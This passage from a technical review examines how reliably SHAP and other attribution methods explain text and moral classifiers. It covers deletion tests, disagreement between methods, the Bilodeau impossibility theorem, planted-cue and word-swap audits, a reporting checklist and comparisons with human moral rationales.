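| Raw attention | .134 / .221 | .133 / .237 | .087 / .208 |
| Random order | .070 / .279 | .039 / .302 | .020 / .296 |

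SHAP clearly beats raw attention, Grad-SAM and random order on all three datasets. The attention-gradient method matches SHAP on SST-2, where their confidence intervals overlap. On IMDb, it has much better comprehensiveness, possibly because SHAP's estimates get worse as texts get longer, but SHAP has better sufficiency. The attention-gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it takes far less compute than SHAP.

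The printed formula makes the effects look smaller than they are. It adds the results of removing the top 0, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and divides by five, although only three of those steps remove any tokens. If Eggen and colleagues computed the scores this way, SHAP's score of .219 on SST-2 corresponds to an average drop of .365 over those three steps.

On SST-2 sentences of up to 15 tokens, exact Shapley values reached a comprehensiveness of .215, compared with .216 for SHAP's estimates. More accurate estimation would apparently not improve SHAP's result on texts this short.

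LIME did worse than SHAP in the deletion tests of Leemann and colleagues, mainly because of its results on GPT-2. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that broken text harms both methods and has a language model write fluent variants instead. It reports better results than LIME and Partition SHAP on SST-2, a hate-speech dataset and a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. ROC-AUC measures how well a ranking separates important words from unimportant ones. On SST-2, it was .681 for LIME-LLM and .665 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients as the token vectors move in small steps from a neutral baseline to the actual text. Fluent variants often change whole phrases, which makes it harder to isolate one word.

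Averages can also hide differences between groups of texts. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six methods across combinations of metric, model and dataset. The quality of SHAP's explanations differed significantly by gender in 59% of these combinations, compared with 57% for LIME and 49% for Integrated Gradients. An auditor who asks whether a moral classifier treats "mother" and "father" differently should therefore report deletion results separately for tweets about women and men. Otherwise, readers could mistake a difference in explanation quality for a difference in how the classifier treats the two words.

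### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) coined the term "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* for cases where attribution methods explain the same prediction differently. They interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies. 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw values from different methods couldn't be compared, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

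Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, while rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same position. In the running example, SHAP ranks the words by absolute size as "betrayed", "never", "friends", and leave-one-out ranks them as "never", "betrayed", "friends". Both methods have the same top two words but in a different order, so for those words the feature agreement is 1 and the rank agreement is 0. The rank correlation across all three words is .5 if we rank by absolute size and 1 if we rank by signed value, so anyone reporting disagreement needs to state which ranking they used.

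Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that study was below .5. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

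Disagreement between attribution methods still matters in practice. Of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods. Some added further methods to compare explanations.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, compared Integrated Gradients with Partition SHAP on a BERT model that reads a transcript of someone describing a picture and fills in a dementia diagnosis as a missing word. They averaged each token's Integrated Gradients values over the transcripts and listed the ten tokens that pointed most strongly towards dementia and the ten that pointed most strongly away. Partition SHAP gave the same average direction for 11 of these 20 tokens, and the rank correlation between the two methods was .362. Both results could easily be due to chance. If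 the signs were coin flips, 11 or more would match about 41% of the time, and with 20 tokens, the correlation would have to reach about .45 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

However, the two analyses differed in more than the method. The Integrated Gradients values are averages over five models trained with different random seeds, whereas the SHAP values come from one model. The Integrated Gradients values varied a lot between those five models. For example, "cookies" had a mean attribution of .11 and a standard deviation of .19. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also limited SHAP to 500 evaluations per transcript. That was probably too few to split every group of tokens in a picture description, which could have given some tokens the wrong sign.

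Attribution methods can also disagree about which words matter most across a whole corpus. In *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) trained a classifier to predict from American football fans' Reddit comments how likely their team was to win. They then ranked words by their median attribution under leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP. "Commentators" stood out with leave-one-out and LIME but not with SHAP. To save computation, they had dropped long comments from the SHAP analysis and grouped words together. When they grouped words into grammatical phrases instead, "these commentators" appeared in SHAP's list. The choice of features seems to explain at least part of the disagreement.

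### Wrong answers and different questions

When two explanations conflict, at least one of them may be wrong, and at least one must be if both estimate the same quantity, as two Kernel SHAP runs with different seeds do. Researchers can also detect errors by planting a rule, so they know the right answer in advance. Delaunay planted rules in which either of two triggers was enough for a decision. Once one trigger pushes the probability close to 1, the other can add very little, which hides the relation between them. SHAP interaction values found 89% to 100% of the planted pairs when computed in log odds, but only 57% to 82% when computed in probabilities.

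Sarpong and Commey instead trace most conflicts between methods to differences in what the methods compute: the value function, the reference text, the path from the reference to the actual text, the kind of perturbation, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. On this view, the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. They also cite an impossibility theorem which implies that some disagreement is unavoidable.

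The running example supports this reading. SHAP and leave-one-out use the same classifier and removal method, and both are calculated correctly. They rank different words first because leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one word, while SHAP divides the difference between the text's score and the base value among the words.

But an auditor could also use this reading to excuse a bad explanation, since any strange result might answer some other question. To guard against this, the auditor can run both methods on the same classifier and texts, with the same features, the same output scale and, where possible, the same replacement for missing words. If the conflict disappears, the settings caused it. If it remains after both methods have had enough model runs, the methods probably measure different things, and the auditor has to decide which one suits the audit. The dementia study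 can't show which explanation is right, because its two analyses differ in several of these settings and because Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did not run deletion tests on the SHAP values.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove faithfulness either, because two methods that share a misleading mask can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a training goal, so that different methods give more similar explanations of the resulting model. This could help a developer building a new classifier, but an auditor has to explain a classifier that already exists.

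### Deletion tests on moral classifiers

No published study seems to use deletion tests to compare SHAP with other attribution methods on a moral classifier. Fu and Rizoiu deleted the words that CHARM itself selects as evidence, and Constantinescu and colleagues removed one word to check a LIME attribution, but neither test measured how well SHAP performs.

The closest comparison is Aghababaei's master's thesis on BERTAgent, a fine-tuned transformer that scores how much agency, or capacity for purposeful action, a text expresses. Like betrayal, agency is a social concept that often depends on context. Aghababaei compared four attribution methods on tweets about Covid-19, film reviews, a dataset of slurs and a set of short texts. Sequential Integrated Gradients, which follows a separate path for each word, did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ordinary Integrated Gradients came close,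 GradientSHAP was in the middle, and DeepLIFT did worst.

GradientSHAP estimates attributions from gradients at random points between the text and randomly sampled baselines, so its result is weak evidence about Partition SHAP, which runs the model on masked texts. In the thesis, which is more informative about masks, Integrated Gradients did worse with mask tokens as its baseline than with zero vectors, padding tokens or an average vector. The deletion test removed the token vectors from the input, so none of the four baselines had the advantage of matching it exactly.

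An attribution method can pass a deletion test on one classifier and fail it on another, so results from sentiment or agency models may not hold for a moral classifier, even one built on BERT. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tested Integrated Gradients on their main model and on an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same data. They masked the tokens that pointed towards dementia and then restored them. Restoring the top 20% raised the dementia probability by .081 in the ordinary classifier but lowered it by .035 in the main model, although the main model was slightly more accurate.

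Researchers could run the missing comparison on the seven public Tomea classifiers. They would need to test each label separately, using only tweets to which the classifier assigns that label. If a tweet's betrayal probability is .01, no deletion can lower it by more than .01, so even a perfect ranking would look useless. Testing SHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and a random ranking with several removal methods would show whether SHAP's rank among them depends on deleting text with SHAP's own mask.

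## What attributions cannot prove, and testing words directly

An auditor may suspect that a classifier marks tweets as harm because they name a certain group, and want to know how it would score the same tweets about another group. A high SHAP value for the name does not reliably answer this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods may do no better than guessing on such questions.

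### Two classifiers with the same attribution

Take the invented text "She ___ her friends", in which only the missing word varies. In the reference data, "thanked", "betrayed", "deceived" and "left" fill the gap equally often. Two classifiers give these betrayal scores:

| Word in the gap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| thanked | 0 | .60 |
| betrayed | .60 | .60 |
| deceived | .60 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 |
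| **Average** | **.30** | **.30** |

With marginal values, "betrayed" gets an attribution of +.30 in both models, which is its score minus the average. But replacing "betrayed" with "deceived" leaves model A's score unchanged and removes all of model B's. Model A's scores roughly follow the meaning of betrayal, while model B scores thanking friends like betraying them. Using a mask token doesn't reveal this difference either. If both models score the masked gap at 0, "betrayed" gets +.60 in each.

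The auditor could also run SHAP on the text with "deceived", and the word would get +.30 from model A and −.30 from model B. But this requires running the classifier on the edited text, and that text's score already answers the question.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues consider attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the reference data:

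Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[ *f*(*X*) ]

This is local accuracy with the average as the base value. A method is linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model does. For a model of the form *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ), the attribution of feature *j* must be what it would get if *f*ⱼ were the whole model. SHAP with marginal values has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. For such an additive model, they leave only one possible attribution:

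φⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − E[ *f*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ) ]

The attribution therefore depends on the score at the actual value and on an average, and many different models can share both.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the auditor's task as a hypothesis test. In the example, the null hypothesis is that swapping in "deceived" changes nothing, and the alternative is that it removes the score. The auditor sees only the attributions and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

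specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who flips a coin gets a specificity and a sensitivity of .5, and one who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. No rule that uses only the attributions can make the two sum to more than 1. In the example, suppose the auditor rejects the null hypothesis with probability *q* on seeing +.30. Specificity is then at most 1 − *q*, because Model A satisfies the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is at most *q*, because Model B satisfies the alternative.

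The general proof constructs such a pair of models for any two behaviours, and shows that any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution. It first sets how each model behaves near the input, such as rising or falling with the feature. It then raises or lowers the model's output elsewhere until the average over the reference data produces the desired attribution.

The construction requires reference data outside the neighbourhood, so that the tilt can change the average. The class of models must also include these piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous inputs and marginal values, and they expect similar results for conditional values and for discrete features with more than a few possible values. Words are discrete, so the theorem does not strictly cover text classifiers, although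 the four-word example does not require continuous inputs.

This theorem limits what complete and linear attribution methods can reveal. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient, which is not complete, can reliably detect the effect of a sufficiently small change to a feature. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem to argue that some disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable, but it does not prove that.

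### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee for every model in a rich class, but an auditor has one trained classifier. Training makes some behaviours more likely than others. BERT has learned from general text that "betrayed" and "deceived" occur in similar contexts, so fine-tuning seems more likely to produce model A than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure from the data or the training procedure might make attributions more useful in practice. So attributions may still help an auditor form good hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them.

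Two further results weaken this reply. In the first, which concerns the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues took models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, drew *a* from a normal distribution, and asked whether the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 matched the sign of the model's slope there. For reference data that meet a mild condition, the attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models.

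The second comes from trained neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 inputs per dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output and whether the output varied an unusual amount. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

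None of the datasets contained text, so the results may not carry over to text classifiers. Slightly changing one pixel is a much smaller intervention than replacing a group name. SHAP's image explainer also hides pixels in groups, which makes it poorly suited to questions about a single pixel. Still, the experiments show that training a network on real data is not enough to make its attributions informative about small edits.

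Some applied researchers have nevertheless read SHAP values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

Attributions also don't prove that a word is associated with a label in the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP and other popular methods give non-zero importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but help the model correct for another feature. Suppose "attack" occurs in tweets about violence and about football, and "match" is equally common in tweets with and without the harm label. A classifier can lower the harm score when it finds "match", to cancel the misleading effect of "attack", and SHAP will give "match" a negative value. That value still helps an audit,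 because the classifier does use the word. Someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead the people who rely on them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of running the model on many edited inputs and checking the outputs. They prove that this works for a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, an auditor tests whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs have an over 90% chance of detecting such an effect and never produce a false alarm. By the same formula, one pixel would need only five runs. Testing a single word is even simpler because the list of replacements is finite. In the invented case, four runs per model are enough to describe the gap completely.

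### Word swaps and their controls

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied a harmless version of the group-name problem. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. In the test reviews, they replaced the original actor's name with each of the two planted names. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over four trained models.

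| Review | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A single name thus lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 30 points. The swap alone doesn't prove that this particular name was responsible, because a classifier might react to any unfamiliar name. For one model, Eshuijs and colleagues also tested random names of the same gender and token length. The model classified 83.1% of positive reviews correctly with a random name and 63.5% with the name from negative reviews. Random names did little harm, so the loss came mainly from what the model had learned about one actor.

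An imperfect cue also lowered accuracy. In another test, each planted name was in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and 20% of those reviews had the opposite label. Accuracy fell by 4 points on reviews where the name suggested the wrong label. In a moral corpus, a city or group name would usually be an imperfect cue too, and probably a much more frequent one.

The right controls depend on what the classifier may have learned. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which each Yelp review began with the sentence "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city. In the training data, countries became more common as the rating rose, and cities less common. BERT predicted 65.0% of ratings correctly on test reviews with the same pattern, but only 38.1% when the pattern was reversed. The test sentences used countries and cities that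 were not in the training sentences, so BERT had learned to use the difference between the two categories and not just a list of names.

Swapping one country for another would probably have missed this, because both belong to the category that BERT associated with high ratings. A moral classifier could also raise the harm score by the same amount for every ethnic group. Swapping one group for another would then have no effect, even though the label depends on whether a group is named. An auditor needs controls from inside the category to find unequal treatment and from outside it to find a reaction to the category as a whole.

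### How often attributions find a planted cue

Planted cues also make it possible to test attribution methods, because the researchers know which word the classifier uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, propose this procedure:

1. Invent two tokens that do not occur in the data. Insert one of them into each of a number of copied texts, and let the token determine the label, whatever the text expresses. Add the copies to the original training data.
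2. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts with planted tokens. The first classifier should be right almost every time, and the second about half the time.
4. Explain the first classifier's predictions, and count how often the planted token ranks first.

The third step confirms that the classifier uses the planted token and that nothing else in these texts predicts the label. The BERT models passed with at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Unlike a deletion test, this procedure doesn't depend on how the evaluator removes words.

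Bastings and colleagues also planted two-token cues. In one type, a token determined the label only if a certain other token was present. In another, the order of the two tokens determined the label. The score for these cues is the share of the planted tokens that rank in the top two. Each cell below gives the results for BERT on short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

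| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | .99 / .99 / .99 | .99 / .87 / .99 | 1.0 / .96 / 1.0 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | .98 / .99 / 1.0 | .88 / .77 / .59 | .77 / .71 / .78 |
| LIME, mask token | .98 / .93 / .99 | .62 / .76 / .58 | .78 / .67 / .70 |
| Integrated Gradients, log odds | .71 / .99 / .69 | .58 / .62 / .50 | .71 / .61 / .47 |
| Integrated Gradients, probabilities | .48 / .80 / .28 | .48 / .47 / .29 | .56 / .48 / .29 |

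With 3,000 masked copies per text, LIME almost always found a single planted token but often missed part of a two-token cue. Results depended heavily on settings. On SST-2, LIME's score for tokens in context fell from .88 to .62 when it used the mask token instead of the unknown-word token. Integrated Gradients found the single planted token in toxic comments 69% of the time with log odds and 28% with probabilities.

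Gradient size worked best for BERT, although it does not show whether a word raises or lowers the score. It did much worse on an LSTM, where it found only about half of the tokens in most two-token cues. Each result comes from one trained model and one run, so small differences in the table mean little.

No published planted-cue study on text seems to report a hit rate for SHAP on single words. Bastings et al. and Eshuijs et al. tested LIME and Integrated Gradients instead. Zhou et al. computed SHAP values for 100 Yelp texts and found that the planted cue had a larger average value than other tokens. A few very large values could produce that average, so it doesn't show how often the cue ranked first. The closest result is from Delaunay, who used SHAP interaction values to find most of the planted trigger pairs.

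LIME's results suggest that SHAP would also find most single-word cues, since both methods score a text with many different sets of words masked. This is only a guess, but an auditor could check it by planting a token that determines the harm label in a copy of the Twitter corpus, training a classifier on that copy, and seeing whether SHAP finds the token. The test would show whether the auditor's mask, output scale and number of model runs are adequate for finding a cue that strong. It would be less informative about weaker cues, such as a group name that only shifts the odds, and its result might not hold for the classifier under audit, which was not trained on the planted token.

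### An audit of one group name

Suppose an auditor suspects that the word "Hungarians" drives the label "harm". SHAP can nominate words for testing, and swaps can then test them:

1. Decide in advance which output to measure, which control names to use, and how large an effect would matter. Here the output is the harm probability, and an average effect of .05 would matter.
2. Run SHAP on one part of the collection. For each word, record the mean attribution to harm, the number of tweets and the variation between them. Nominate the words with high means, and add any group names that were under suspicion from the start.
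3. Collect fresh tweets that mention Hungarians, from neither the classifier's training data nor the part used in step 2.
4. Replace "Hungarians" with each of five other nationalities, such as "Norwegians" and "Bulgarians", that fit the grammar and have a similar number of tokens. Run the classifier on every version.
5. Insert "Hungarians" into fresh tweets about the control groups, and compare the scores again.
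6. Replace the name with words for people that do not refer to a nationality, such as "neighbours" or "teachers".

The auditor needs fresh tweets because a word can reach the top of a long list partly by chance, and its effect would then look too large if measured on the same tweets. The auditor needs the names from outside the list because a mean attribution near zero does not show that a word has no effect. Step 5 is necessary because tweets about Hungarians may differ from other tweets in topic or tone.

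Some swaps change a tweet's moral content. A tweet about the Hungarian uprising of 1956 makes no sense with "Norwegians" swapped in, and a true accusation against one government may be false of another. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should remove such tweets. The auditor should also swap the words before any automatic text cleaning, so that the classifier receives the edited tweets in its usual format.

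For tweet *i*, the effect is the harm probability with the suspected name minus the average over the control names:

*d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(Hungarians) − mean of *p*ᵢ(control names)

With *n* tweets, an average effect *d̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*d̄* ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*

Suppose 400 tweets give an average of .08 and a standard deviation of .20. The interval runs from .06 to .10, which is entirely above the .05 threshold the auditor chose in advance. An interval from −.01 to .02 would have been good evidence against a meaningful average effect in these tweets, while one from −.05 to .15 would have been inconclusive.

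The auditor should also report how many labels change, because a shift from .10 to .18 doesn't change the label if the threshold is .5. Suppose the auditor compares the "Hungarians" version of each of 400 tweets with a version that contains one randomly chosen control name, and finds that "Hungarians" adds the harm label to 44 tweets and removes it from 8. The net increase is 36 tweets, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5.6 to 12.4.

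These intervals account for the choice of tweets but not the choice of control names. To check how much the control names matter, the auditor can treat each one in turn as the suspect. An effect of .08 for Hungarians is unusual if the other nationalities have average effects between −.03 and .03, but not if theirs range from −.10 to .10. Counting near-identical tweets as independent makes the interval too narrow. And if the auditor tests 20 names that have no effect, about one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. Using 3.02 instead of 1.96 in the formula corrects for testing 20 names and widens the interval in the example to .05 to .11.

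Comparing the SHAP values with the results of the swaps can help explain the values. If "Hungarians" has a high attribution, and replacing it with another nationality doesn't change the harm score but replacing it with "neighbours" lowers it, the classifier probably responds to nationality words in general. If none of the swaps changes the score, the high attribution may come from masked fragments that are unlike real tweets. If the attribution is near zero but the swaps clearly change the score, the word may raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others.

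The swaps in step 4 also take little compute, at six model runs per tweet compared with several hundred for a complete SHAP partition tree. But they only test words someone has chosen, so they can't replace SHAP for finding candidate words.

### A reporting checklist

Other researchers can assess the nomination step only if they know how the auditor computed the attributions. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use methods such as SHAP. The last column shows invented entries for the audit above.

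| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | model, training data and explained output | BERT trained on the Twitter corpus; log odds of harm |
| R2 | features and any processing of the scores | whole words; signed means over at least 20 tweets |
| R3 | baseline or reference data | text with every word masked |
| R4 | value function | single reference |
| R5 | choice of coalitions | random orders, each followed by its reverse |
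| R6 | axioms that the method satisfies or violates | local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry |
| R7 | number of model runs, random seeds and uncertainty | 50 orders per tweet; five seeds; standard errors |
| R8 | sanity checks | attributions change when the model's weights are random |
| R9 | a measure of faithfulness or stability | comprehensiveness; overlap of top words between seeds |
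| R10 | known failures that may apply | unnatural masked texts; opposite effects that cancel out |

The full checklist calls for at least one measure of each kind under R9. R8 guards against explanations that hardly depend on the model. If a classifier with random weights produces nearly the same word list as the trained one, the list can't show what the trained classifier has learned.

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not a standard the field has agreed on. Following it would still have improved the Tomea study, which omits details about its SHAP settings that fall under R1, R3 and R7.

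None of the ten items requires word swaps. An auditor could complete the list and still claim, from attributions alone, that a group name drives the harm label. An audit report should therefore also state how many fresh tweets the auditor used and how many they excluded, list the control names, and give the size of the effect with its confidence interval.

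## Comparing attributions with the words people mark as moral

Word swaps show whether a classifier relies on a word, but not whether people would consider that word morally relevant. To test this, researchers compare the words with high attributions to rationales, which are the spans that annotators marked as moral. The crowd workers in the Tomea study saw only word lists, but these annotators read the whole text, so they can mark "sold out" when a tweet says it about a mayor and leave it unmarked when a tweet says it about umbrellas.

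### A dataset of moral rationales

Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, present 3,000 tweets with moral labels and rationales: 1,067 in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. For each tweet, an annotator followed three steps:

1. Decide whether the tweet expresses any moral sentiment.
2. If it does, choose one to three of the ten virtue and vice labels, starting with the most prominent.
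3. For each label, highlight the words that support it. Each span should be the smallest piece of text that conveys the moral sentiment, and different labels should have different spans where possible.

According to the guidelines, people often express moral concerns without moral words. One example is a sports fan who vows to stand by a team whether it wins or loses 10–0. The vow counts as loyalty, although no single word in it means "loyal".

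Five graduate students did all the annotation, two for Portuguese and one each for English, Italian and Persian. Trager and colleagues discussed difficult cases with the annotators, but those discussions can't show how often a second reader of the English, Italian or Persian texts would have marked different words.

The tweets come from earlier hate-speech collections, and almost half are hate speech. The Portuguese ones date from the resignation of a justice minister under President Jair Bolsonaro, which may be why loyalty and betrayal are so common among them. A classifier that matches these rationales well might mainly be picking out insults or the vocabulary of one political event.

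### From word scores to an overlap score

SHAP gives every word a number, but a rationale only records whether a word is in or out. Researchers therefore choose a threshold and select the words that score above it. If *M* is the set of selected words and *H* the set that the annotator marked, the two usual measures are

token-level F1 = 2 |*M* ∩ *H*| / (|*M*| + |*H*|)

Jaccard overlap = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M* ∪ *H*|

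Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sets share no words. Suppose an annotator marks "sold out" in "The mayor sold out Baltimore", and the SHAP values for betrayal are .01 for "The", .08 for "mayor", .22 for "sold", .12 for "out" and .28 for "Baltimore".

| Threshold | Selected words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | mayor, sold, out, Baltimore | .50 | 1 | .67 | .50 |
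| .10 | sold, out, Baltimore | .67 | 1 | .80 | .67 |
| .20 | sold, Baltimore | .50 | .50 | .50 | .33 |
| .25 | Baltimore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 varies between 0 and .80 when only the threshold changes. Even the best F1 doesn't reveal the fault an auditor is looking for, which is that the city's name has the highest SHAP value. An auditor should therefore also list the selected words that fall outside the rationales.

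The area under the precision-recall curve measures how high the marked words rank, so it needs no threshold. In the example, the marked words "sold" and "out" rank second and third. Precision is 1/2 at rank two and 2/3 at rank three, for an average of .58.

Finding evidence against a label does not raise the score on any of these measures. A word like "never" can have a large negative SHAP value for betrayal, but a positive threshold excludes it, and annotators mark only the words that support a label.

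### How closely people and language models agree with the rationales

The two Portuguese annotators agreed well on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa above .60 for every label. Their rationales overlapped less completely. The average Jaccard overlap was .55 to .63 and the token-level F1 was .63 to .70, depending on whether the rationale was for the first, second or third label. These figures come after a round of discussion that raised agreement, so two people working independently would probably agree less. A method that reaches an F1 of .70 against one annotator may match that person about as well as a second annotator would.

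Trager and colleagues also asked two language models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini, to detect hate speech, name the moral labels and quote the words that supported those labels. The table shows the results for prompts that contained no examples. Each cell gives the F1 for hate speech, the F1 for moral labels and the Jaccard overlap with the human rationales.

| Language | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o mini |
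|---|---|---|
| English | .74 / .32 / .35 | .74 / .25 / .30 |
| Italian | .84 / .34 / .37 | .83 / .38 / .41 |
| Persian | .70 / .33 / .31 | .64 / .23 / .27 |
| Portuguese | .64 / .26 / .29 | .62 / .27 / .24 |

The moral scores are low even though the test counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of a tweet's labels. Neither four examples in the prompt nor a request to reason step by step helped consistently. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini's overlap on Portuguese fell to .10.

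The models also quoted longer passages than the annotators marked, which lowers the overlap even when the passages contain the right words. Part of the gap also seems to come from tweets with several rationales. When Trager and colleagues compared the model's words with each of a tweet's rationales and kept the best match, Llama's overlap on Portuguese rose from .29 to .56. Both models date from 2024, so current models may do better.

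The words a model lists when prompted to explain its classification are also not an attribution, because they may be the words people usually give as reasons rather than the words that affected the classification. The overlap scores therefore measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### SHAP as a baseline

No one seems to have measured how much SHAP attributions overlap with the words people mark as moral. The closest figures come from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026), which describes a guardrail, a filter that checks a user's request before a language model answers it. This guardrail classifies a request as safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe.

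For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same requests and used SHAP to explain its probability of "unsafe". They added up the SHAP values of each word's pieces, chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate texts, and applied it to the test texts. The table gives the token-level F1 of the larger models, each tested on data from its own training source.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
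|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | .32 | .33 | .18 |
| SHAP | .46 | .40 | .21 |
| Separate word classifier | .70 | .70 | .45 |
| Guardrail trained on both tasks | .80 | .76 | .66 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that training a model to produce explanations is more effective than explaining it after training. But the reference labels came from GPT-4o mini, and the last two methods learned from labels of the same kind, while SHAP used them only to set one threshold. The comparison therefore favours methods that learned how GPT-4o mini marks words.

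GPT-4o mini also marks words differently from a person. One expert marked 50 requests from each test set, and the kappa between the expert's labels and the generated ones was .54, .55 and .44. Most of the differences were in where a phrase ends. GPT-4o mini often marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone", and token-level F1 counts the missing word as an error.

The separate word classifier is the clearest example of why overlap with the words people marked can't be used to measure faithfulness. Its overlap is much higher than SHAP's on all three datasets, but it learned only to label words, so its output can't explain why the request classifier blocked a text.

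Islam and Surdeanu tested the faithfulness of their own guardrail by masking the words it marked with most confidence. On AEGIS2.0, the larger model's F1 for unsafe requests fell from .88 to .66 with one word masked and to .38 with three. This is good evidence that the marked words matter to the guardrail, though they did not compare the results with masking random words. Running the same test on SHAP's words would have been a fairer comparison than measuring overlap.

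SHAP's scores varied less with the training data than the guardrail's did. On AEGIS2.0, SHAP's F1 stayed between .41 and .46 whichever of the three datasets the classifier was trained on, while the guardrail's F1 dropped from .80 to .53 when it was trained on ToxicChat.

### Training attention on moral rationales

Developers can also use rationales while training a moral classifier. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) introduce Supervised Moral Rationale Attention (SMRA) in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*. They tested it on 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese Instagram comments, half of them offensive. The moral labels are the five foundations, each covering both its virtue and its vice, plus a nonmoral label.

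SMRA uses the attention weights from BERT's special start token to every other token in the last layer. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss when these weights differ from the rationale:

ℓ = ℓ_label + α × (1/*L*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

Here *L* is the number of tokens, *a*ᵢ is the attention weight of token *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked the token and 0 otherwise. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, which applies only to comments with a moral label and marked words.

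In the mayor example, *r* is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. If the attention weights are .1, .2, .2, .1 and .4, the average squared difference is .33. Splitting all the attention equally between "sold" and "out" lowers it to .10, the minimum when the weights must sum to 1.

The table compares BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, before and after the change.

| Measure | Hate speech | Moral labels |
|---|---|---|
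| Macro F1 | .903 → .911 | .757 → .772 |
| Token-level F1 with rationales | .846 → .896 | .725 → .966 |
| Share of comments with Jaccard above .5 | .761 → .836 | .235 → .235 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | .173 → .153 | .845 → .906 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | .066 → .043 | .055 → .056 |

The classification gains are 0.9 points for hate speech and 1.5 points for moral labels. With 700 test comments, the first gain is about six more correct answers, which could be chance. For mBERT, a multilingual model that did poorly on these comments from the start, SMRA lowered the F1 for moral labels from .197 to .170.

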